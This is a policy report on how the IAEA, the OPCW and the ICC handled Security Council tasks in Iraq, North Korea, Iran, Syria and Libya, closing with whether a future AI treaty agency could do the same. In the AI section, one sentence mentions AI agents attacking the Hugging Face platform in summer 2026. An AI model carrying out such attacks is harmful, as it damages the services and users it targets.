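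The panel had answers to most of these objections. Visiting the town would have been dangerous because an armed group held it, and people had since disturbed the crater. The panel had itself reported the discrepancy in the hospitals' recorded times. It could not tell whether staging or chaotic record-keeping explained the discrepancy, but did not think it outweighed the other evidence. The failure to take samples at Shayrat is harder to excuse, since the investigators were already there, although a negative result six months after the attack would have proved little. The objections also do not refute the chemical evidence, because a rebel group staging the attack would have had to obtain the government's ingredient or copy how the government made it.

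Russia had vetoed a one-year renewal of the Mechanism on 24 October, two days before the report came out, saying that the Council should read the report first. On 16 November it vetoed a second American draft, which eleven members supported. A rival text, which would have required the Mechanism to revisit its Khan Shaykhun finding, received four votes. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension to allow time to negotiate. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it on 17 November, and the Mechanism closed. In April 2018, after reports of a chlorine attack in Douma, near Damascus, Russia vetoed an American draft for a replacement.

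### The treaty members take over

Britain led a group of states that called a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no member has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so it passed with about eleven votes to spare.

The secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019 (OPCW, 2026). Like the Mechanism, the team examines attacks in which the secretariat has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. It excludes those on which the Mechanism had issued a report, so it never reopened the Khan Shaykhun case.

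| Investigator and date of finding | Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism, August 2016 | Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Mechanism, August 2016 | Sarmin, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Mechanism, August 2016 | Marea, 21 August 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| Mechanism, October 2016 | Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
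| Mechanism, October 2017 | Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| Mechanism, October 2017 | Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |
| Team, April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| Team, April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Team, January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
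| Team, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |
| Team, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The attacks differed greatly in scale. *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (Global Issues, 2021) reports that the cylinder dropped on Saraqib affected at least 12 people. The two cylinders that hit apartment buildings in Douma killed 43 people whom the OPCW team could name (OPCW, 2023).

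The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the party used chemical weapons. The OPCW, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, calls this the standard that international fact-finding bodies consistently adopt. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team does not try individuals, but the secretariat passes the evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

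Douma led to the worst dispute over the OPCW's honesty. In 2019 someone leaked an engineering assessment in which an OPCW inspector judged that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from a helicopter. Russia and Syria said that the secretariat had suppressed it. Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor, replied that the inspector had lacked access to much of the evidence. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team later examined in detail the theory that the attack was staged, and rejected it. An agency that publishes only its agreed conclusion will struggle to show that it weighed dissent fairly, even when it did.

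In July 2020, after the report on Ltamenah, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia and China voted against. The OPCW had never before punished a member in this way, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

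### Did the members have the power?

Russia, China and Syria argued in 2018 that the Conference had exceeded its powers under the Convention. No article gives the secretariat a general power to identify those who used chemical weapons, and in their view adding one requires an amendment, which any single member can block by voting against it. They also said that the Conference had intruded on the Security Council's role. Under Article XII, members bring cases of particular gravity to the Council and the General Assembly, and the Council decides which state has threatened the peace and what should follow.

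Supporters of the 2018 decision rely on Article VIII, under which the Conference oversees the Convention and may act to promote its object and purpose. They can also point to the Verification Annex, whose rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information they come across that might identify the origin of the weapons. The decision builds on that requirement by directing the secretariat to report "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

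That answer is good but incomplete. The rule in the annex covers what inspectors happen to learn during an investigation, and a standing team that sets out to find perpetrators goes further. Unlike the team's work, an Article IX investigation also needs an accusing state and gives the Executive Council a chance to stop it. But Article IX does show that the drafters expected the OPCW to find out whether a particular member had used chemical weapons, which is a form of attribution.

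The charge that the team intrudes on the Council's role seems weaker. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace and security. The team imposes nothing, and its findings leave the Council as free to act as before. Russia had voted in 2015 for OPCW staff to help identify perpetrators under a Council mandate. It could consistently argue that only the Council could authorise such work, but not that the work was improper for OPCW staff.

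No court has ruled on the question. In November 2018 the members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included the new work. Russia still objected in September 2026, when its representative told the Council that this function of the secretariat had no legitimacy, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

### What one veto could end, and what it could not

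Russia ended the Mechanism by vetoing its renewal, which twelve of the Council's fifteen members supported. It has not been able to end the team, because at the OPCW it has no veto and only one vote among 193. The team has no expiry date and remained in place after the government it was investigating fell.

However, the OPCW team lacked the Council's power to give orders. Fadel Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria under Assad refused to cooperate with the team. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documented abuses by Assad's government. Resolution 2118 still required Syria to cooperate with the OPCW, and the secretariat could argue that this covered the team. Syria could reply that the team was unlawful and therefore not part of the OPCW's proper work. Only the Council could have settled the dispute with a binding decision,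 which Russia could have vetoed. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives the team no authority over armed groups or states that are not parties to it.

Losing the Council's authority mattered less in practice than on paper. The Mechanism had that authority, but its work led to no Council sanctions because a permanent member could veto penalties as well as the investigation itself. The treaty members could not impose an embargo, but they did suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

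Moving the task also changed who paid for it. A trust fund supports the team along with other OPCW work in Syria. Governments had given or pledged 64.3 million euros by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The 34 contributing states include the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia or China. The team's finding against Islamic State is some evidence that donors do not dictate its conclusions, although few governments would have objected to that finding. Donors could more easily influence how much work the team can do, since they can stop paying without a vote.

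### Syria after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Arias went to Damascus in February 2025, and by Abdulghany's account the new authorities recognised all of the OPCW's mandates, including the team's. OPCW staff began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 and have kept a regular presence in the country since October. Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026) describes the investigation of Kafr Zeita as the first in which Syria cooperated with the team. The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation* reports that Syria's ambassador cited the team's finding on Kafr Zeita before the Security Council in March 2026. Access to witnesses, sites and archives should matter more than his endorsement, which is weak evidence that the finding is right because the new government has its own reasons to blame the old one.

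The secretariat has partly reversed the 2015 split between establishing whether chemical weapons were used and identifying who used them. Since June 2025 a single Office of Special Missions has handled both questions, along with what Syria failed to declare. Investigators can share evidence more easily, but no second organisation now reviews their work, as the Mechanism did with the Fact-Finding Mission's.

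In May 2026 OPCW staff found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, and Syria amended its declaration in June. In August OPCW staff verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told members in November that a team had identified what was probably more equipment from Syria's chemical weapons programme. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

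The work has also had setbacks. Syria reported to the OPCW that 75 old cylinders were at an abandoned military site, but someone then removed them and cut them up for scrap. OPCW personnel left the country on 17 March 2026 because of the security situation in the region and returned that spring. Syria's ambassador says Israeli attacks have at times stopped the destruction work, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

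Some weapons may have to be destroyed where inspectors find them, since moving old munitions can be dangerous. The Executive Council approved a faster procedure for this in its decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The secretariat wants each destruction plan to preserve evidence of past attacks, because prosecutors can't use a bomb to help identify a perpetrator after it has been cut up. Russia called the decision a dangerous precedent.

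On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything demanded of it in 2020 first, and Syria had settled no further questions about its declaration since 2024. In November 2025, however, the Conference had allowed the Executive Council to decide in the light of "any progress made". The Convention's members could relax their own penalty as circumstances changed, without asking the Security Council. Restoring the rights did not release Syria from its duties under the Convention or stop the search for perpetrators.

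The Director-General still sends monthly reports to both the Executive Council and the Security Council, and the 155th reached the Security Council in late August 2026. These reports also cover the team's work, so the Security Council receives regular updates on an investigation that it did not authorise and cannot end by withholding a mandate.

The Council's discussion has changed more than the paperwork. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates was asking for meetings on the subject only once every three months, according to the United Nations, and the United States regretted that two permanent members would not speak. At the September 2026 meeting, Syria announced the destruction of the bombs, and both the United States and Russia praised its cooperation.

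Russia told the same meeting that it had always wanted to settle the open questions and close the file, but that the Council could not move on until the secretariat corrected its methods. Even if the secretariat reports that Syria's declaration is complete, Russia or any other permanent member could keep resolution 2118 in force by vetoing a decision to end it.

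## Whether an agency may refuse, and what the cases show about independence

The IAEA and the OPCW accepted the tasks the Security Council gave them in Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Libya, so nobody has had to rule on whether they could have refused. The legal texts suggest a limited right to refuse. An agency that has promised to help the Council probably cannot decline work that its treaty allows and that it has the means to do. It can decline work outside its treaty, and its governing body can set terms for work within it.

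### Whom a Council decision binds

In May 1991, Blix relied on both Chapter VII and the relationship agreement when he told the IAEA's Board that the agency had to cooperate. Chapter VII supports that conclusion less than he implied.

Whether an agency may refuse a mandate depends partly on the verb the Security Council uses. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the research group Security Council Report, finds that Chapter VII resolutions usually include some non-binding provisions. "Decides" usually marks a binding provision, while "urges" creates no duty. In resolution 687, the Council decided that Iraq must give up its nuclear weapons programme, which left Iraq no lawful choice, but it requested the IAEA's Director General to inspect the programme.

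Whether an agency may refuse also depends on whom the Council's decisions bind. The Charter obliges UN members to carry them out, but a treaty does not normally bind an organisation that never agreed to it. In the preamble to *Resolution 2118* (2013), on Syria, the Council recalled this obligation for member states, not for the OPCW.

Lawyers who want to close this gap cite Article 48(2), which requires governments to carry out Council decisions through the agencies they belong to. Security Council Report accepts that governments must ensure that their organisations comply, but finds "some ambiguity" about whether a decision binds the organisation itself. There is little practice to resolve this. The United Nations survey for the 1970s found no Council decision taken expressly under Article 48 and no constitutional argument about its meaning.

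An agency's members do not always belong to the UN either. In April 1991, Switzerland and both Koreas were members of the IAEA but not of the UN. Switzerland had cooperated with some UN sanctions while insisting that it did so voluntarily.

A European court went further in 2005, in a case about UN sanctions on suspected terrorists. As Security Council Report recounts, the Court of First Instance held that the Charter bound the European Community "in the same way as its Member States", although the Community was not a UN member. The court reasoned that governments could not escape their Charter duties by giving powers to an organisation they had founded. But it based this conclusion on the Community's own treaty. The European Court of Justice set the judgment aside in September 2008, ruling that European courts had to review such sanctions for compliance with fundamental rights.

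The 2005 reasoning also supports a duty to withhold aid from a sanctioned state better than it supports a duty to assist the Council. If governments may not supply Iraq, they should not be able to supply it through the IAEA, and the agency did suspend its technical cooperation with Iraq in 1990. But this doesn't mean the agency must lend the Council its inspectors.

### The agency's own promise

The relationship agreement is a much better basis for a duty because the agency is a party to it, so it does not matter that the agency is outside the UN. The complaint that members never consented to the new task is also weaker, since they either approved the agreement or later joined an agency that already had this duty. But they consented only to "information and assistance", and in 1957 few of them can have expected that to include searches of Iraqi military bases.

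Other organisations promised the Council less than the IAEA did. In the *Agreement Between the United Nations and the International Bank*, approved in 1947, the World Bank "takes note" of its members' obligation under Article 48(2) but promises only to "have due regard" for the Council's decisions on sanctions and force. It agrees to give the Council information, but may withhold anything it judges would betray a confidence or disrupt its operations. The UN accepted that decisions on loans were for the Bank's independent judgment, and either side can end the agreement on six months' notice. A World Bank president asked to run inspections could refuse without breaking this agreement, whereas Blix was not free to refuse under the terms the IAEA's members had accepted.

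The IAEA's promise to cooperate still has a limit. The Board cannot use an agreement with the UN to give the agency powers that the Statute withholds. If the Council asked the IAEA to look for biological weapons, the agency would have good grounds to refuse. Resolution 687 was a less clear case. The Statute does not mention demolishing weapons factories, but Article III requires the agency to act in conformity with UN policies that further safeguarded disarmament. The International Court of Justice has also accepted that organisations have implied powers, not written in their treaties, where they need them to achieve their objectives. On these grounds, destroying a nuclear weapons programme is probably within the IAEA's powers. The OPCW has a clearer ground for refusal, because its promise to cooperate is expressly limited to the scope of the Convention.

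Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, cites the International Court's rule that each organ determines its own jurisdiction "in the first place at least". The IAEA's Board would therefore presumably decide where the agency's jurisdiction ends. Getting a second opinion from the Court is harder. The World Bank, for example, may ask the Court about legal questions arising from the Bank's work, but not about the Bank's relationship with the UN.

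### Accepting a new power

Sarooshi, an Oxford lawyer, argues that when states try to give an organisation a power by treaty, the grant has no legal effect until the organisation accepts it. He derives this from the rule that a treaty creates neither rights nor duties for a third party without its consent. A Council resolution is not a treaty between states, so his argument applies to Council tasks only by analogy. UN members gave the Council authority over states that no ordinary group of states has, which is a possible objection to the analogy, but the agency itself is not a party to the Charter.

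An agency may accept a task through a resolution of its deliberative body, or through a declaration or action by the head of its secretariat, so long as the intention is clear. On this view, Blix may have accepted the Iraq task for the IAEA when he set up the Action Team, three weeks before the Board met. That assumes he had the authority to do so, but the Board's later approval made it unnecessary to argue the point.

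Sarooshi also distinguishes granting an organisation a new power from asking it to use one it already has. States that grant a new power can arguably attach limits to its use, but if the organisation already had the power, only its founding treaty governs what it does. His example is Bosnia in 1995, when Russia maintained that the NATO-led force could do only what the Bosnian parties had agreed to. Sarooshi thinks Russia was wrong, because the Council used its own powers to authorise the force and did not need the parties' consent.

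The distinction explains much about the inspection cases. In North Korea the Council asked the IAEA to monitor a freeze that its safeguards agreement already let it monitor, so the Council had little basis for telling inspectors how to do it. In Iraq the Council gave the agency rights of search and destruction that it could not otherwise have claimed, on the condition that UNSCOM would choose which undeclared sites to inspect.

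An agency that uses the Council's coercive powers should expect to give up some independence, because the Council is likely to want control over their use. Defence lawyers before the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a war crimes court that the UN and Sierra Leone set up by agreement, argued that the Council had unlawfully passed its responsibility to a body outside the UN's direct control. The court tried their clients anyway. In 2007, however, the European Court of Human Rights treated the Council's delegation of powers to the NATO-led force in Kosovo as acceptable because the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control".

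### What practice supports

The Council's practice fits Sarooshi's view better than it fits a duty to obey. Security Council Report describes a "cooperative approach" in which the Council avoids explicit demands on other organisations. For example, the Council "encouraged" the NATO-led force in Afghanistan to keep training the country's security forces, especially its police. It asked the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in conflict diamonds, to report "as appropriate" and "when possible". An exception is Resolution 1441, in which the Council "directs" the IAEA's head to report Iraqi interference.

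The agencies' record of accepting Council tasks is weaker evidence of a duty to accept them than it seems, because governors who vote for a task may believe they must or may simply want it done. But the IAEA's Board acted as though it had some choice in 2015, when it accepted the Iran work only as far as funds allowed.

A Council request that is not binding still creates a limited duty. Security Council Report found no presidential statement that Council members clearly meant to be binding, a finding that would cover the 1994 statement on North Korea. It also quotes Judge Hersch Lauterpacht's view that a state must consider a recommendation in good faith but need not follow it. If the same duty applied to agencies, an agency could not ignore a request, but it could refuse and give its reasons.

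### Terms set in advance: the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, sets out the Council's role instead of leaving it to a general promise of cooperation.

Under Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute, the Council, acting under Chapter VII, may refer a "situation" to the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. As The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains, this can extend the court's jurisdiction to a state that never joined it. Article 16 lets the Council suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. Under Article 53, the Prosecutor decides whether to investigate and may find no reasonable basis to proceed. The Council can then ask the judges to review that decision, and they can ask the Prosecutor to reconsider. In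 general they cannot order a prosecution, though a refusal based only on "the interests of justice" may need their approval. Under Article 115(b), the court's funds include UN money, particularly for the cost of Council referrals, subject to the General Assembly's approval.

The Council has referred two situations to the International Criminal Court, Darfur in western Sudan in March 2005 and Libya in February 2011. Neither Sudan nor Libya belonged to the court. The Prosecutor took about two months to decide to investigate in Darfur and less than a week in Libya. The Council had named no suspects, and in Darfur the Prosecutor brought cases against rebel commanders as well as government figures, including the sitting president, Omar al-Bashir.

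In practice, Article 16 protected that choice. The African Union wanted the Council to suspend the case against Bashir, but a suspension needs nine votes and no veto, and the Council never adopted one. A single permanent member can therefore keep an ICC investigation going by vetoing its suspension. The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria, however, needed the Council to renew its mandate, so Russia alone could end it with a veto.

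The funding clause, Article 115(b), failed almost completely. It allowed UN funding but did not require it, and in both referrals the Council stated that the UN would bear none of the costs. These fell on the court's members and on any state that wished to contribute. The United States, which was not a member, had opposed paying for the court.

The Statute also did not oblige the Council to follow up. In a case that the Council referred, judges can report to it that a state has failed to cooperate. They did so repeatedly after Bashir travelled abroad without being arrested, and in 2014 after Libya failed to hand over Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of its former ruler. The Council took no action against those states. In December 2014 the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigation in Darfur to use her resources elsewhere. The court convicted a Darfur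 militia leader, Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, in October 2025, but only after he had given himself up.

The ICC's founders could protect the court's own decisions, but they couldn't write a rule that would make the Council spend money or political effort later.

### The cases side by side

The IAEA and the OPCW had no such detailed terms, and their independence varied from one question to the next.

| Question | Iraq, 1991–2007 | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Iran, from 2006 | Syria's declared weapons, from 2013 |
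|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the task? | The Director General; the Board noted his actions | The Board, a week after the Council's request | The Board, in 2015 and again in 2025 | The OPCW's Executive Council, before the Security Council voted |
| Who directed the field work? | The Director General, but UNSCOM chose undeclared sites until 1998 | The Director General | The Director General | The OPCW's Director-General; the UN ran security and logistics |
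| Who drew findings, and who judged? | IAEA staff reported; the Council judged its resolutions and the Board judged safeguards | IAEA staff reported; the Board judged safeguards | IAEA staff reported; the Council judged its resolutions and the Board judged safeguards | OPCW staff reported; the Executive Council and the Security Council could both judge |
| Who supplied money, staff and intelligence? | UN funds and donors; experts on loan; mainly American and allied intelligence | The IAEA's own inspectors; American images before the freeze | IAEA inspectors; donors met about 44 per cent of the cost after 2015 | Both organisations, trust funds, and governments lending ships and plants |
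| Who could end it? | The Council, subject to a veto | The Board or the Council on paper; North Korea in practice | The Board can stop the reports; any Council resolutions in force need a Council vote | The Secretary-General closed the Joint Mission; the reporting duty needs a Council vote |
| What happened to ordinary treaty work? | Separate safeguards visits stopped for years | The full check of North Korea's declaration had to wait | It continued, with limits on technical aid | The secretariat delayed or cancelled some of it |

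### When the governing body votes

Approval by the governing body gives the Director General an instruction from inside the organisation. A government that dislikes the task then has to argue with a majority of the agency's members, rather than just accuse the staff of taking orders from the Security Council. Even China, Iran and Russia relied on this principle in October 2025, when they told Grossi that a Board resolution was his only guide. A vote also lets members attach conditions, as the IAEA's Board did in 2015 when it set an end date.

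The order of the votes is weaker evidence of who is in charge. The OPCW's Executive Council voted first on Syria, but Russia and the United States had drafted the terms. When the Security Council met that evening, the Secretary-General reported that the UN and the OPCW already had a preliminary agreement (UN Security Council, 2013). In Libya, neither body was imposing much, since the OPCW (2016) describes its decision as a response to the government's own request.

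### Findings and verdicts

In all four cases, inspectors reported what they had found and governments judged the state's conduct. Inspectors therefore did not have to recommend penalties, but governments could still use their reports selectively.

Wellens, in *The Practice of the (UN) Security Council with Regard to Treaties*, traces how the Council responded to the IAEA's reports on Iraq. Resolution 487, adopted in 1981 after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, noted the agency's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily. In 1991, a month after the IAEA Board found Iraq in breach, the Council condemned Iraq for violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998 the Council called Iraq's refusal to work with UNSCOM a "flagrant violation" but did not apply that label to Iraq's restrictions on the IAEA, even though the two bodies had the same right of access.

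Resolution 1441 shows how a small drafting choice can let governments bypass the inspectors. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)* (2018), a commentary in an Oxford University Press collection, compares the drafts. The United States and Britain first wanted a further Iraqi breach to authorise force automatically. France wanted the Council to decide after the inspectors had reported. In the final text, the Council would meet on receiving a report under paragraph 4 "or" paragraph 11, and only paragraph 11 mentioned the inspectors. The United States said that a member state could therefore report a breach too. China, France and Russia referred only to reports by the inspectors.

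Attribution makes it even harder to separate fact-finding from political judgment. Any use of a chemical weapon breaks the Convention, so once investigators name a member state as the user, governments have very little left to judge except the penalty.

### Intelligence and money

The IAEA and the OPCW both needed governments to tell them where to look, but they were most independent when they could check a claim against material they had collected themselves. In 2003, IAEA inspectors used what they had learned about Iraq's centrifuges in the 1990s to test American claims about aluminium tubes. Investigators of the Khan Shaykhun attack compared its sarin with samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's stockpile. An agency that throws away its archive when a task ends will depend more on intelligence services the next time.

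The Council secured no budget in advance for any of the four tasks, and governments gave generously when they wanted the result. There is no good evidence that donors used funding to obtain a particular conclusion, though they could limit the work by not paying. The ICC was in a worse financial position than the inspectors because the Council ruled out UN funding from the start.

### When the Council cannot agree

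A veto preserves whatever will happen if the Council does nothing. One permanent member could keep the open-ended Iraq mandate in force by blocking its termination, close the Joint Investigative Mechanism by blocking its renewal, or bring back the sanctions on Iran by blocking a resolution to keep them lifted. The terms of each resolution favored a different side, and they were set before anyone knew what the dispute would be about.

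Division also lets governments read the same text in opposite ways. The Oxford commentary recounts that American and British diplomats assured the Council in November 2002 that resolution 1441 had no "hidden triggers" for war. Four months later both governments argued that Iraq's breaches had revived a 1990 permission to use force. The commentary finds that position hard to support, and the earlier assurances are good evidence against it. The inspectors had no way to make the Council settle the dispute. UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles of working chemical or biological weapons in 731 inspections when the invasion began.

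A split in the Security Council may occasionally help an agency. When ElBaradei contradicted American claims in March 2003, three permanent members openly opposed the war. He would probably have had less support if the Council had been united.

### Do Council tasks damage an agency's standing?

Iraq and Iran provide the best evidence that Council mandates affect an agency's independence. In June 1991 the Council sent Blix to Baghdad with the head of UNSCOM and a senior UN official to demand access for inspectors, as the IAEA's chronology records. The head of a technical agency was acting as the Council's envoy to a defeated state. UNSCOM's choice of sites and the inspectors' dealings with intelligence services then gave Iraq more to complain about.

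In September 2025 Iran's foreign minister warned that restoring UN sanctions would nullify the inspection agreement he had just signed with Grossi, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran responds to sanctions threat*. The agency had not started the process of restoring sanctions, known as snapback, and could not stop it, but Iran could respond by cutting off the agency's access. RUSI's *Snapback*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, treats the episode as part of a wider crisis of legitimacy for international institutions.

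North Korea and Syria count against the general claim. North Korea accused the IAEA of partiality in March 1993 over special inspections under an ordinary safeguards agreement, before the Council had asked the agency to do anything there. In Syria, the fiercest attacks on the OPCW's honesty concerned investigations of who had used chemical weapons and how, much of which the OPCW's own members had authorized. By contrast, its Council-backed mission to destroy Syria's chemical weapons won it wide respect, and it received the Nobel Peace Prize two weeks after accepting the task.

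An agency seems to lose its reputation for neutrality when it makes findings against a state with powerful friends. This can result from a Council task or a vote of the agency's own members. Council tasks add the risk that the agency will suffer for decisions it had no part in, such as sanctions or air strikes.

### Do they bring access and authority?

The Security Council's mandates for Iraq in the 1990s and Syria in 2013 clearly went beyond the agencies' treaties. Inspectors could enter undeclared sites in both countries, and in Syria the Council let states remove chemical weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them to transfer.

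The authority could also outlast the original task. In July 2020, after the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team had blamed Syria for attacks at Ltamenah, the Executive Council criticised Syria for not giving the team access "as required by" resolution 2118, according to HSToday, an American security news site. The Security Council had not created the team and could not have agreed to do so, but the OPCW's members could still cite a duty it had imposed seven years earlier. The resolution strengthened their argument, but Syria continued to refuse access.

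A Security Council order achieves little by itself. In 2006 the Council demanded wider access for the IAEA in Iran and North Korea, and neither government granted it. Inspectors got into Iraq and Syria because those governments had strong reasons to give way. Iraq had just lost a war and was under an oil embargo when it accepted resolution 687. Syria faced the threat of an American attack, and its ally Russia had helped to write the terms. In each case, the Council's resolution defined what inspectors could do once inside.

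An agency's inspection rights under a treaty are narrower than those under a Council mandate, but they can last longer. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in January 2000 under Iraq's safeguards agreement, while the Council's own inspectors were still outside the country. In 2026 Iran rejected the Council's resolutions but still admitted inspectors to Bushehr under a 1974 agreement.

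## Whether an AI treaty agency could take Council tasks

As of late 2026, no treaty agency inspects AI, so the Security Council has none to which it could assign the task. Several proposals for such an agency exist, though, and governments would find it easier to agree on how it should work for the Council before they know which state the first task will concern.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The nearest thing to an AI treaty agency is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and 25 other states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The agreement takes effect once three signatories ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists WAICO's functions, which include matching supply and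 demand among members, training, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software. None of the functions involves inspection, and Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI.

WAICO could refuse a Security Council request to search a data centre because the task fell outside its mandate, much as the IAEA could refuse to look for biological weapons. WAICO's members could extend the mandate by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those voting. But American officials would be unlikely to trust the findings of an organisation that China devised and hosts.

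The United Nations has no talks under way on a treaty to regulate AI, according to Magliveras. Its members disagree about how much of the discussion of AI should take place there. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 on 25 November to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the European Union objected.

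The Security Council has discussed AI since 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that AI agents had attacked that summer. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, but he did not say who would do the verifying.

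Governments at the Security Council meeting disagreed about how to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. None of these reports mentions a resolution, and the Council does not appear to have given anyone a task on AI.

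Secretary-General António Guterres went further at another Council debate on 24 November, asking for common methods to verify the risks of the most advanced systems and for "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Both an inspection agency and a panel of auditors with no right to enter buildings would fit that description.

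Talks between the United States and China have produced more than the UN meetings, though nothing that involves inspectors. In May 2026 Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and, by the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces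 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither report on the Shenzhen summit says whether the November round took place.

Specialists whom VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to carry little besides warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information in it. Protecting such information would be harder for an inspection agency, because its staff would see the systems themselves.

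### What the proposals say about the Security Council

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would promote research, share benefits, develop safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A second treaty, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency by controlling the trade in advanced chips. States could import these chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation.

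In this scheme, the states that control the chip supply impose the penalty, and they don't need a Security Council vote to do so. Belfield's outline of the two institutions does not mention tasks from the Council or referral to it. If drafters copied the IAEA's Statute closely, they would include a duty to report non-compliance to the Council, but they would still have no rule for tasks the Council gives the agency. The IAEA's members left that to the agency's relationship agreement with the UN.

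The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would stop work towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until someone knows how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction a likely result of building such systems with present methods. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

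The proposed agreement would give control to an Executive Council (unrelated to the OPCW's) whose first members would be the United States and China. Other powerful states could join later, but the drafters want to keep membership small so that the rules can change quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. States that tried to stay outside would face chip export controls, sanctions and, "if needed", disruption of their AI projects. The overview of the agreement's main parts gives the Security Council no role in judging compliance or assigning tasks.

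The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, would already sit on the Executive Council. Taking a matter to the Security Council would give Britain, France and Russia a veto as well. If relations between the United States and China broke down, neither body could act against either country.

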